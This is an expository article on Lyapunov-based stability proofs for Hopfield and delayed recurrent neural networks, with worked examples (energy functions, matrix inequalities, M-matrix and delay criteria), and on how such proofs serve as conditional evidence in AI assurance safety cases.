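# Lyapunov Analysis of Hopfield and Delayed Neural Networks and Its Use in AI Assurance

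## Stability, Lyapunov functions and what an assurance claim says

In a recurrent neural network, units feed their outputs back into one another, so the network's activity can keep changing after an input arrives. Depending on the connections, that activity may come to rest, repeat in a cycle or wander without repeating. Lyapunov analysis, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out in 1892, is a way of proving that a system comes to rest. The proof involves finding a single quantity, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, that keeps falling until the system stops. Since the 1980s, control theorists and circuit theorists have applied the method to recurrent networks named after the physicist John Hopfield, and later to versions with delayed signals.

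Such proofs also interest people who work on AI assurance, which means justifying a claim that a system behaves acceptably under stated conditions. A proof covers every starting point and input that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof is about an equation, so someone still has to show that the equation describes the machine.

### The network as an equation

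Zhang, Wang and Liu (2014), in *A Comprehensive Review of Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the Hopfield network as

du/dt = −Au + Wg(u) + U.

Here u is a list of n numbers, one for each neuron, and du/dt is its rate of change. A is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, which make each neuron's activity decay when it receives no input. The function g applies an activation function, typically an S-shaped curve such as tanh, to each number separately. W is the matrix of connection weights. Its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly the output of neuron j pushes neuron i up, if the entry is positive, or down, if it is negative. U is a constant external input. The list u is the network's state, which determines, together with future inputs, how the network evolves. If signals take time to travel, the state must also include the recent values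 of u.

The equation began as the description of a circuit. In the version that Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, analysed, each neuron is an amplifier whose input voltage uᵢ charges a capacitor Cᵢ:

Cᵢ duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ gⱼ(uⱼ) − uᵢ/Rᵢ + Iᵢ.

The sum is the current that arrives from the other amplifiers through resistors. The size of Tᵢⱼ is one divided by the connecting resistance, and its sign depends on whether the wire comes from the amplifier's normal or inverted output. The term uᵢ/Rᵢ is leakage, and Iᵢ is a fixed current. Dividing by Cᵢ gives the matrix form, with leak rates 1/(RᵢCᵢ) in A, weights Tᵢⱼ/Cᵢ in W and inputs Iᵢ/Cᵢ in U.

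Stability proofs rarely use the exact shape of g. They use a sector bound, an assumption that the slope of the activation function lies between two known numbers:

δ⁻ ≤ (g(a) − g(b))/(a − b) ≤ δ⁺ for all a ≠ b.

Some proofs need only the case b = 0, which limits the ratio of g to its input. For tanh the two bounds are 0 and 1, since its slope is 1 at zero and falls toward 0 on either side. A proof that uses only these bounds holds for every activation function within them, which helps when a real amplifier's curve differs slightly from the textbook one. According to Zhang and colleagues, early work assumed bounded and strictly increasing activations. Later work lets either slope bound be positive, negative or zero. Looser bounds require a proof to cover more functions, so it is more likely to fail for a network that is in fact stable.

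### Equilibrium, local and global

An equilibrium is a state u* at which the network stays if undisturbed, so that −Au* + Wg(u*) + U = 0. It is stable if trajectories that start close to it remain close. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is an r > 0 such that |u(0) − u*| < r implies |u(t) − u*| < ε at all later times. It is asymptotically stable if those trajectories also converge to u*. Asymptotic stability is local if it holds for starting states in some neighbourhood of u*, and global if trajectories converge to u* from every starting state, in which case there can be only one equilibrium.

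A single neuron shows the difference between local and global stability. Let its state x follow x' = −x + w tanh(x), where x' is dx/dt. With w = 0.5, the only equilibrium is zero, and every trajectory converges to it. With w = 2, there are three equilibria, at zero and roughly ±1.92. Trajectories that start positive converge to +1.92 and those that start negative converge to −1.92, so these two equilibria are locally but not globally stable. Zero is unstable because any perturbation, however small, drives the state away from it.

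The kind of stability a network needs depends on its purpose. A memory network needs many locally stable equilibria, one for each stored pattern, so that a state that starts near a pattern converges to it. A network built to solve an optimisation problem should have a single, globally stable equilibrium, because any other equilibrium it settles into may be a wrong answer.

### Lyapunov's method on one neuron

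Take w = 0.5 and pretend not to know how the trajectories go. Let V = x², which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Along any trajectory,

dV/dt = 2x·x' = −2x² + x tanh(x).

Since tanh(x) has the same sign as x and is never larger in absolute value, x tanh(x) lies between 0 and x². Hence dV/dt ≤ −x² = −V, which implies V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−t). Taking square roots gives |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−t/2). This proves that every trajectory converges to zero at least this fast, without solving the equation.

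V is a Lyapunov function. To prove global asymptotic stability in general, a Lyapunov function must be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, grow without limit as the state moves away from the equilibrium, and decrease along every trajectory except the one that stays there. Hopfield's energy function for his circuit is similar to V, but covers many neurons and many equilibria.

With w = 2, the same V rises near zero because zero is unstable there. More often, a failed attempt leaves stability undecided, since another V might have worked. Control theorists use the term "conservatism" for the gap between what a sufficient condition can prove and what is true of the system. For example, a test that requires |w| < 1 ignores the sign of the weight, so it rejects w = −2, even though negative feedback of that strength pulls the neuron to zero faster than leakage alone would. Several early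 criteria for large networks had this weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, those that used matrix norms and similar measures depended only on absolute values.

### Linear matrix inequalities

When a network has many neurons, the search for V is usually done by computer. The usual candidate is V = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products in which P is a symmetric matrix of unknown weights and ᵀ marks the transpose. For a linear system x' = Ax, where A now stands for any square matrix, dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. V is therefore a Lyapunov function if P is positive definite, meaning that xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x, and AᵀP + PA is negative definite, meaning that xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x < 0 for every nonzero x. Lyapunov showed that the linear system is stable if and only if such a P exists, as Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues report in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (1994).

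For example, in the system x₁' = −x₁ + 4x₂ and x₂' = −x₂, both variables eventually decay to zero, but the sum of squares x₁² + x₂² at first increases from the starting point (1, 1). A weighted sum V = x₁² + p·x₂² can prove stability instead. The matrix AᵀP + PA then has −2 and −2p on its diagonal and 4 in the other two places, and it is negative definite when 4p > 16, so any p above 4 gives a valid proof. This kind of condition is called a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because the unknown p enters the matrix only to the first power.

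Linearity makes the search tractable. If two choices of P satisfy the inequality, so does every weighted average of them, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. In the 1940s, Anatoly Lur'e and others in the Soviet Union checked such conditions by hand for systems with two or three state variables. According to Boyd and colleagues, the change came with the interior-point method that Nesterov and Nemirovskii extended to matrix inequalities in 1988. After that, an engineer could treat a problem as practically solved once it was in LMI form.

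The sector bound brings activation functions into the same scheme. Return to the single neuron, write g for tanh(x), and let V = px². Because g has the sign of x and is no larger, g(x − g) is never negative. Add 2λg(x − g) to dV/dt, with λ > 0 another unknown. If even this enlarged total is negative, dV/dt certainly is. The total comes to

−2px² + 2(pw + λ)xg − 2λg²,

which is negative for every x and g, other than both zero, exactly when 4pλ > (pw + λ)². For w = 0.5 the choice p = λ = 1 succeeds, since 4 > 2.25. For w = −2, which the crude size test rejected, p = 1 and λ = 2 succeed. For w = 2 no choice does. A little algebra shows that a solution exists whenever w < 1, so here the LMI misses only the borderline case w = 1, where the neuron still settles, but ever more slowly. Large networks seldom get so tight an answer, and conservatism tends to grow as extra terms enter the equation.

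Neural-network theory took about twenty years to adopt matrix inequalities. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described memory as a flow of the system's state, using neurons that were either on or off. Cohen and Grossberg (1983) proved convergence for a broad class of continuous networks with symmetric weights, and Hopfield published the circuit model in 1984. From 1989 researchers added signal delay to the equation, because real amplifiers take time to switch. Matrix inequalities came into use in about 2002, when Liao, Chen and Sanchez applied them in *Delay-dependent exponential stability analysis of delayed neural networks*. They became popular because solvers were readily available and because extra unknowns, like λ above, let researchers prove stability in more cases. Zhang and colleagues also note that the conditions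 have grown so long that they lose physical meaning, and that often only worked examples can show which of two conditions is better.

### Stability under disturbance

Everything so far assumed a constant input. A system can be stable in that setting and still diverge under a small disturbance. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) gives the example x' = −x + (x² + 1)d, with disturbance d. The state decays to zero when d = 0 but goes to infinity when d is held at 1. Even a disturbance that fades to zero can make the state diverge. If d = 1/√(2t + 2), then x = √(2t + 2) solves the equation and grows without limit.

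Input-to-state stability (ISS) rules this out. It requires that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|),

where sup|d| is the largest size the disturbance ever reaches. The function β bounds the effect of the starting state and shrinks to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with its size. In words, the system forgets where it started, and from then on a small disturbance can cause only a small deviation. Contraction, a neighbouring property, compares two trajectories under the same input with each other.

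The neuron with w = 0.5 is input-to-state stable (ISS). With a disturbance d, its equation is x' = −x + 0.5 tanh(x) + d. The leak exceeds the feedback in magnitude by at least |x|/2, so |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t/2)|x(0)| + 2 sup|d|. Sontag notes that if one ISS system drives another, the chain is also ISS.

### The parts of an assurance claim

Safety engineers usually organise assurance around a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A stability proof can supply evidence for such a case, but it cannot replace the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published case about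 cyberattacks for attaching evidence directly to a claim without reasoning to connect them. A safety case that cites a theorem about an equation as a fact about a machine has the same gap, because it doesn't argue that the equation describes the machine.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes absolute claims (for example, that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces) from comparative claims (for example, that it is at least as safe as the previous version). A mathematical proof supports a conditional claim, that a property holds if the system follows a given equation and its inputs stay within given limits. By itself, it supports neither an absolute nor a comparative safety claim.

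Computer scientists who verify software have long stated the conditions their results depend on. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes their procedure, which takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns a yes or a no, sometimes with a proof. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the environment is listed separately because writing it down exposes the assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and defines its guarantee relative to the world model. For a stability proof, it helps to list the physical system separately from its model, which gives five parts.

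| Part | In the one-neuron example |
|---|---|
| System | A circuit with one amplifier, a capacitor and a feedback resistor |
| Model | x' = −x + 0.5 tanh(x) + d |
| Allowed inputs | Any disturbance d between −0.1 and 0.1, with a start between −1 and 1 |
| Property | x never leaves the range −1 to 1, and after ten time units it stays within 0.21 of zero |
| Proof | The leak outweighs the feedback by at least half of the state's size |

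### Three questions for any stability proof

A stability proof applies to a system only if the model matches that system. Hopfield's equation assumes that the amplifiers are fast compared with the circuit's charging time and that signals cross the network in considerably less than that time. A circuit that breaks either condition follows a different equation, so the proof does not cover it. Seshia and colleagues stress that learning adds a difficulty, because a system that keeps training on new data drifts away from the verified model.

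The proved property may not be the one wanted. A theorem may guarantee that a memory network always settles on some pattern, but not which one, so a network that recalls the wrong memory every time can still satisfy the theorem. For some tasks, nobody can write down the wanted property. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a car's vision module that has to tell humans from other objects. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, such as the minimum distance it keeps from any object.

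Whether anyone can carry out the check depends partly on the system's size. A symmetric matrix P for n neurons has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, which is 3 for two neurons and 500,500 for a thousand. Delay multiplies the number of unknowns. One function that Zhang and colleagues list for networks with varying delay contains seven such matrices, or about 3.5 million unknowns for a thousand neurons.

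## Proofs that networks without delay settle

The oldest convergence proofs for these networks don't require a search for a matrix P. Hopfield wrote one energy formula that works for a circuit of any size, provided its weights are symmetric, meaning that neuron i affects neuron j exactly as j affects i. Later proofs drop the symmetry requirement, but most apply only to networks with a single equilibrium, which are suitable for only some tasks.

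### Hopfield's energy function

In the circuit equation, write Vᵢ = gᵢ(uᵢ) for the output of amplifier i. Hopfield assigned the circuit the energy

E = −½ ΣᵢΣⱼ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ + Σᵢ (1/Rᵢ) ∫₀^Vᵢ gᵢ⁻¹(V) dV − Σᵢ IᵢVᵢ.

The first sum is low when neurons joined by positive weights have outputs of the same sign and neurons joined by negative weights have opposite ones. The integral, in which gᵢ⁻¹(V) is the input that produces output V, adds a cost for driving an output away from zero. The last sum is low when outputs agree with the external currents. (Hopfield's paper prints a plus sign before this sum, but his next line requires a minus.)

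To find dE/dt, differentiate the three parts in turn. The first gives

−Σᵢ (dVᵢ/dt) Σⱼ ½(Tᵢⱼ + Tⱼᵢ)Vⱼ.

This is where symmetry comes in: if Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ, their average is just Tᵢⱼ. The integral gives Σᵢ (uᵢ/Rᵢ)(dVᵢ/dt), because gᵢ⁻¹(Vᵢ) = uᵢ, and the last part gives −Σᵢ Iᵢ(dVᵢ/dt). Together,

dE/dt = −Σᵢ (dVᵢ/dt)(Σⱼ TᵢⱼVⱼ − uᵢ/Rᵢ + Iᵢ).

The second bracket is the right-hand side of the circuit equation, so it equals Cᵢ duᵢ/dt. By the chain rule, dVᵢ/dt = gᵢ′(uᵢ) duᵢ/dt, and therefore

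dE/dt = −Σᵢ Cᵢ gᵢ′(uᵢ)(duᵢ/dt)².

Here the proof uses the assumption that activations are increasing, which makes gᵢ′ positive. Capacitances are positive and squares are never negative, so E never rises, and it stays constant only when every voltage has stopped changing. If T were not symmetric, the bracket would contain the average of Tᵢⱼ and Tⱼᵢ and would no longer match the circuit equation, so the sign of dE/dt would be unknown.

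E is not strictly a Lyapunov function, because it has no single lowest point at which it is zero. Zhang and colleagues note that the proof therefore relies on LaSalle's invariance principle. The principle is that if a continuous function never rises along a bounded trajectory, the trajectory must approach states from which the function can stay constant forever. In Hopfield's circuit, those states are the equilibria.

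Hopfield mapped E for two neurons that excite each other with T₁₂ = T₂₁ = 1. When the gain (the slope of the activation function at zero) is 1.4, E has two minima, one with both outputs at about 0.57 and the other with both at about −0.57. As the gain falls, the minima move toward zero and merge there when the gain reaches 1. At lower gains, zero is the only equilibrium. In larger networks, minima disappear one at a time as the gain falls, so a memory circuit with low-gain amplifiers can lose stored patterns even if its weights don't change.

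### The Cohen–Grossberg theorem

Cohen and Grossberg proved a similar result for a wider class of equations,

xᵢ′ = aᵢ(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖdₖ(xₖ)].

The factor aᵢ sets how fast unit i responds, bᵢ describes its behaviour in isolation, and dₖ is the signal that unit k sends. The theorem assumes that the numbers cᵢₖ are symmetric and non-negative, that every aᵢ is positive, and that every dₖ is non-negative and never decreases. Further conditions keep the activities positive and bounded. Then the function

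V = −Σᵢ ∫₀^xᵢ bᵢ(s)dᵢ′(s) ds + ½ ΣⱼΣₖ cⱼₖdⱼ(xⱼ)dₖ(xₖ)

has the derivative −Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ′(bᵢ − Σₖ cᵢₖdₖ)², which is never positive. If the signals strictly increase, every trajectory approaches the set of equilibria. Signals that stay at zero until activity passes a threshold need a longer argument. For these, Cohen and Grossberg proved that each trajectory converges to a single equilibrium for almost all choices of cᵢₖ, under mild conditions on the functions.

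Setting aᵢ = 1/Cᵢ, bᵢ = −xᵢ/Rᵢ + Iᵢ, dₖ = gₖ and cᵢₖ = −Tᵢₖ gives Hopfield's equation. Positive weights Tᵢₖ make the corresponding cᵢₖ negative, but the formula for dV/dt holds for either sign. The theorem requires non-negative cᵢₖ to keep activities bounded, but Hopfield's saturating amplifiers keep them bounded without that condition. Because aᵢ may depend on the state, the theorem also covers the Volterra–Lotka equations for competing species, in which a population's growth is proportional to its size.

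No physical circuit has perfectly symmetric weights. Hopfield judged that approximate symmetry would be enough in practice. Cohen and Grossberg gave a counterexample in which three units compete, each inhibiting one neighbour with strength α and the other with strength β. If β > 1 > α and α + β > 2, almost every trajectory with positive activities oscillates forever, however close α and β are to 1.

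A theorem in a later review, Hirsch's *Convergent Activation Dynamics in Continuous Time Networks* (1989), helps to reconcile the two. It covers systems with isolated equilibria and a function that strictly decreases along every trajectory except at equilibria. In these systems, sufficiently small errors of any kind, including a slight asymmetry, leave the state close to an equilibrium in the long run. The theorem does not apply to the three competing units at α = β = 1, because their equilibria fill a whole triangle and so are not isolated. Hopfield's judgement is therefore sound for a typical memory circuit, although the theorem does not specify how much asymmetry a particular circuit can tolerate.

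### Counting equilibria

An energy function shows that a network settles, but not how many equilibria it has. For example, the neuron x′ = −x + 2 tanh(x) has three equilibria, two of them stable, so a network of n unconnected copies has 3ⁿ equilibria, of which 2ⁿ are stable.

Weak connections between neurons preserve the stable equilibria. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights reaching each neuron from the others sum to at most 0.3. When a neuron's state is exactly 1, its leak contributes −1, its self-connection contributes 2 tanh(1) = 1.52, and the other neurons contribute at worst −0.3. The total is positive, so a state above 1 cannot fall below it. By the same argument, a state below −1 cannot rise above it. For each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, trajectories therefore cannot leave the region where every state has the given sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The slope of tanh in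 this region is at most 0.42, so the combined effect of all weights on a neuron is at most (2 + 0.3) × 0.42 = 0.97, which is less than the leak rate of 1. Trajectories in the region therefore converge to one another, and the region contains exactly one stable equilibrium.

Cheng, Lin and Shih (2006), in *Multistability in recurrent neural networks*, used a geometric argument to find general conditions of this kind for networks with and without delay. According to *Neural network models* (2023), later authors proved that the other 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ equilibria are unstable and that staircase-shaped activation functions give more equilibria. A piecewise linear curve with 2r corners can give (2r + 1)ⁿ equilibria, of which (r + 1)ⁿ are stable. These proofs divide the state space where the activation curve bends, so they need the curve's specific form, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a sector bound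 is not enough.

The basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium is the set of starting states that lead to it. Results on basins usually describe convex regions that trajectories cannot leave, bounded by the states that flow into unstable equilibria. For two unconnected neurons with self-weight 2, the basins are the four quadrants. States on the boundary between the two upper quadrants (x₁ = 0, x₂ > 0) all flow to the unstable equilibrium at (0, 1.92).

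A network can have many stable states and still be a poor memory. In the weakly connected network, all 2ⁿ sign patterns are stable, so a stored pattern with one wrong sign is also stable, and the network doesn't correct the error. To correct it, the other neurons must reverse the wrong neuron's sign, which takes a combined input of about 0.53. Connections that strong can make some of the 2ⁿ patterns unstable, and a designer wants those to be the patterns that are not memories.

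### Proofs without symmetry

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that an optimising circuit has the single equilibrium it needs, and many useful circuits are not symmetric. Hirsch relaxed the symmetry requirement by extending the Cohen–Grossberg theorem to chains of symmetric blocks in which each block sends signals only to later ones. Most proofs that allow arbitrary connections use a different Lyapunov function.

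To keep the formulas short, let every leak rate be 1 and every activation slope lie between 0 and 1. Let x now stand for the state's distance from an equilibrium and f for the corresponding change in the outputs, so that x′ = −x + Wf. For strictly increasing activations, fᵢ has the same sign as xᵢ and is no larger in size. Take

V = 2 Σᵢ pᵢ ∫₀^xᵢ fᵢ(s) ds, with every pᵢ > 0.

Then dV/dt = −2 Σᵢ pᵢfᵢxᵢ + 2 ΣᵢΣⱼ pᵢwᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ. Since fᵢxᵢ ≥ fᵢ²,

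dV/dt ≤ fᵀ[P(W − I) + (W − I)ᵀP]f,

where P is the diagonal matrix of the pᵢ and I is the identity matrix. If some choice of P makes the matrix in brackets negative definite, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. Mathematicians then call W − I Lyapunov diagonally stable. P has to be diagonal because any other entry would bring in products such as fᵢxⱼ, whose sign is unknown. This restriction also makes the LMI much smaller, with only one unknown per neuron.

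The M-matrix condition is simpler and stricter. Form a matrix M with 1 − wᵢᵢ on the diagonal and −|wᵢⱼ| everywhere else. *Nonuniform behavior and stability of Hopfield neural networks with delay* (2015) defines an M-matrix as one whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts. For such a matrix there are positive numbers dᵢ with

dᵢ(1 − wᵢᵢ) > Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ|wᵢⱼ| for every i.

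The test requires that, with each neuron's activity measured in a suitable unit, its leak outweighs everything the other neurons can send, even if they all push in the same direction. It uses only the sizes of the connections between neurons but keeps the sign of a neuron's connection to itself. Some versions drop that sign too and use |wᵢᵢ|.

*Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2021) shows that W − I is diagonally stable whenever M passes this test, but can also be diagonally stable when M fails it. The diagonal test is more permissive because it uses the signs of all the weights, so excitation in one direction can offset inhibition in the other.

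Other criteria use the matrix measure, defined for a square matrix A as

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to zero.

The matrix measure μ(A) bounds how fast the length of a solution of x′ = Ax can grow, and if it is negative, every solution shrinks. Its value depends on how length is defined. If length is the largest absolute value among the entries of x, μ(A) is the largest value of Aᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Aᵢⱼ| over the rows, which uses only the sizes of the cross-connections. If length is the sum of the entries' absolute values, columns replace rows. For Euclidean length, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, which also depends on the signs of the cross-connections. Zhang and colleagues group matrix measures with the criteria that use only sizes, which is too broad because the Euclidean measure uses signs as well.

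Tests that ignore signs can still be useful because they are easy to check. Hirsch proved global stability when wᵢᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (|wᵢⱼ| + |wⱼᵢ|) is below 1 by at least the same fixed positive amount for every neuron. If no neuron connects to itself or to more than ten others, weights smaller than 0.1 in magnitude satisfy this condition in a network of any size.

Conditions that are both necessary and sufficient are rarer. Zhang and colleagues report that a network with symmetric weights has a globally stable equilibrium for every S-shaped activation and every constant input if and only if W has no positive eigenvalue. For asymmetric weights, researchers had an exact test for two neurons, but in 2014 they still did not know whether it extended to larger networks.

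Contraction is harder to prove, since it requires any two trajectories to approach each other even while the input changes. According to *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023), a network with symmetric weights contracts if the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1, however large the individual weights. For asymmetric weights, *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) show that diagonal stability of W − I does not guarantee contraction in any fixed measure of length. According to the latter, certifying contraction of an n-neuron network for every activation in the class requires checking 2ⁿ matrix inequalities, which is over a billion for 30 neurons. A single linear matrix inequality (LMI) can replace them, but this test misses some networks that contract.

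### Two neurons by hand

Take two neurons without self-connections:

x₁′ = −x₁ + w₁₂ tanh(x₂), x₂′ = −x₂ + w₂₁ tanh(x₁).

M has 1s on the diagonal and −|w₁₂| and −|w₂₁| off it. Its eigenvalues are 1 ± √|w₁₂w₂₁|, so it passes the test when |w₁₂w₂₁| < 1.

With w₁₂ = −0.5 and w₂₁ = 1.5, the eigenvalues of M are about 0.13 and 1.87, so M passes. Choosing d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1.75 confirms this, since 1 > 0.5 × 1.75 and 1.75 > 1.5 × 1.

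In Davydov and colleagues' example, w₁₂ = −1 and w₂₁ = 2. One eigenvalue of M is 1 − √2, which is negative, so M fails. The diagonal test still succeeds with p₁ = 2 and p₂ = 1. The matrix P(W − I) + (W − I)ᵀP has −4 and −2 on its diagonal and p₁w₁₂ + p₂w₂₁ = −2 + 2 = 0 off the diagonal, so it is negative definite and every trajectory converges to zero.

Changing w₁₂ from −1 to 1 leaves M unchanged, but each neuron now excites the other, zero is unstable, and two new stable equilibria appear.

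| w₁₂ and w₂₁ | M-matrix test | Diagonal test | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 1.5 | Passes | Passes | Settles at zero |
| −1 and 2 | Fails | Passes | Settles at zero |
| 1 and 2 | Fails | Fails | From almost every start, settles near (0.89, 1.42) or (−0.89, −1.42) |

For this pair of neurons, the diagonal test passes whenever w₁₂w₂₁ < 1. This condition doesn't take the absolute value of the product, so weights of opposite sign pass at any strength.

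### What the theorems assume

Hopfield's derivation treats the weights and input currents as constants. If the currents vary, dE/dt gains the term −Σᵢ Vᵢ(dIᵢ/dt), and if the weights vary, it gains −½ ΣᵢΣⱼ (dTᵢⱼ/dt)VᵢVⱼ. Either term can be positive, so the energy can rise. Cohen and Grossberg wanted convergence to survive the slow weight changes that occur in learning networks. Their theorem supports this if learning keeps the weights symmetric and is slow enough for the network to settle before they change much, although the state it settles into may change over time.

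The single-equilibrium tests also need a reliable upper bound on the activation slope. For the pair with weights −0.5 and 1.5, if the true maximum slope is δ, the diagonal entries of M become 1/δ, and the test passes only when δ < 1.15. An amplifier 16% steeper than its data sheet states would invalidate that proof, even though this pair would still settle. With weights 0.5 and 1.5, the same error would matter because zero becomes unstable at the slope where the test starts to fail.

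Finally, the equation must include everything that affects the motion. Cohen and Grossberg note that even a symmetric network can oscillate forever if its feedback passes through intermediate cells that respond slowly, and signal delay can have the same effect.

### Forgetting the starting state

If a network has a globally stable equilibrium for every constant input, the input alone determines where it settles. Hirsch points out that such a network computes a fixed function from inputs to equilibria and does not need to be reset between inputs. A network with several stable states may give different answers to the same input. If it receives input A, then B, then A again, it starts the second run on A from wherever B left it, which may be in a different basin of attraction. Hirsch compares a network run this way to an unreliable finite-state machine.

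In a contracting network, the effect of the starting state fades at a known rate. If two copies of the neuron x′ = −x + 0.5 tanh(x) + d start 2 apart and receive the same input d, they are at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.013, apart after ten time units. This is useful in an optimising circuit, or in a controller that restarts after a power failure, because the effect of a bad starting state soon disappears. Davydov and colleagues add that a contracting network with a periodic input settles into the same periodic response wherever it starts.

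The same property makes long-term memory impossible, because any trace of a brief signal in this neuron fades at the same rate once the signal ends. But with a self-weight of 2, a sufficiently long pulse of height 1 moves the neuron from its negative state to its positive one, where it stays after the pulse ends. *Multistability Analysis for Recurrent Neural Networks with Unsaturating Piecewise Linear Transfer Functions* gives decision making as another task for which a single stable state can be too restrictive.

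Some researchers have designed trained networks to have several stable states. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) describes a unit with an adjustable feedback strength a. With no input, it has one stable state when a is at most 1 and two when a is larger, so changing a switches the unit between forgetting and storing. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) reports that networks learned much better when they were prepared before training to have many reachable stable states.

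Neither Hopfield's proof nor the single-equilibrium tests cover a memory network with asymmetric weights. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) gives a condition for such networks called 2-contraction, which means that the flow shrinks areas but not necessarily distances. This rules out cycles, because the flow would carry a cycle onto itself and so turn the smallest surface spanning it into a smaller one with the same boundary. Trajectories in a Hopfield network are bounded, so 2-contraction guarantees that each one converges to an equilibrium, and it allows the network to have several equilibria.

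## Proofs for networks with delayed signals

The proofs so far assume that a neuron's output reaches the other neurons at once. In real circuits and nervous systems signals arrive late. A single neuron that receives its own output after a delay τ is enough to show how this can keep a network from settling:

x′(t) = −x(t) + b tanh(x(t−τ)).

The feedback is excitatory if b is positive and inhibitory if b is negative. The leak rate is 1, so a neuron without input loses about 63% of its activity during a delay of τ = 1.

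### Why the state becomes a function

The present value of x determines the neuron's future only when there is no delay. With a delay of τ, two copies of the neuron may both be at zero now and still move in opposite directions, because one was at 1 and the other at −1 a time τ ago. To predict the next τ units of time, one needs the value of x at every moment of the last τ units. The state is therefore a function over a time interval. *The ISS framework for time-delay systems* (Chaillet, Karafyllis and colleagues, 2022) calls this function the history segment. The size of a starting state is the largest value of |x| over that interval.

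An ordinary Lyapunov function such as V = x² depends only on the present value of x. When b = 0.5, every trajectory converges to zero at any delay. But if x is 0.1 now and was 2 at a time τ earlier, then dV/dt = 2 × 0.1 × (−0.1 + 0.5 tanh 2), which is about 0.08. V rises even though the neuron is stable, because the neuron is now receiving the large output it produced τ earlier.

### A proof that holds for every delay

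The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Krasovskii's remedy was to include the recent past in V. For this neuron, take

V = x(t)² + |b| ∫ x(s)² ds, with s running from t−τ to t.

As time passes, the integral gains the newest value and loses the oldest, so its derivative is x(t)² − x(t−τ)². Write x for the present value and y for x(t−τ). Then

dV/dt = −2x² + 2bx tanh(y) + |b|x² − |b|y².

Since |tanh(y)| ≤ |y| and 2|xy| ≤ x² + y², the second term is at most |b|x² + |b|y². The y² terms cancel, which leaves

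dV/dt ≤ −2(1 − |b|)x².

If |b| < 1, V decreases whenever x is not zero. The inequality does not contain the delay τ, so the proof holds for every τ.

V is a Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional, where a functional is a rule that assigns a number to a function. According to Chaillet and colleagues, V proves global asymptotic stability if it meets two conditions. It must be bounded below by an increasing, unbounded function of |x(t)| and above by another such function of the size of the whole history, and it must fall at a rate that is positive whenever x(t) is not zero. The rate need not depend on the rest of the history. Conversely, every globally asymptotically stable system in the class they study has such a functional.

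Chaillet and colleagues use almost the same functional for a population of neurons in which τ is the time spikes take to travel along axons. They replace b tanh with any function that is zero at zero and whose slope stays below some ℓ < 1 in absolute value, and they prove exponential convergence. For equations with bounded slopes, exponential stability also implies input-to-state stability.

A condition such as |b| < 1 is delay-independent because it does not involve the delay. In this example it is almost exact, because zero is unstable at every delay if b > 1 and becomes unstable once the delay is long enough if b < −1.

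### When the length of the delay matters

Without delay, strong inhibitory feedback speeds the neuron's return to zero. When the feedback is late, it may push in the wrong direction. Take b = −2. Near zero, tanh(x) is approximately x, so the equation becomes x′ = −x − 2x(t−τ). Substituting x = e^(λt) gives

λ + 1 = −2e^(−λτ).

Zero is locally stable if every solution λ has a negative real part. At τ = 0 the only solution is λ = −3. As τ grows, stability can end only when a solution reaches the imaginary axis, where λ = iω. Comparing absolute values on the two sides gives 1 + ω² = 4, so ω = √3. The real parts then give cos(ωτ) = −1/2 and the imaginary parts give sin(ωτ) = √3/2, and the smallest positive solution is ωτ = 2π/3. Zero therefore loses stability at

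τ = 2π/(3√3) ≈ 1.21.

At this delay, the linear equation oscillates with a period exactly three times the delay, so each correction arrives a third of a cycle late. At slightly longer delays, small oscillations grow until tanh levels off and limits them. This transition is a Hopf bifurcation.

Marcus and Westervelt, in *Dynamics of Analog Neural Networks with Time Delay*, derived a simpler limit for networks with symmetric weights, and also tested it on a circuit. Near zero, such a network separates into independent equations like the one above, with b equal to the gain times an eigenvalue of the weight matrix. If b is the most negative of these values, their condition for avoiding sustained oscillation is

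τ < π/(2|b|).

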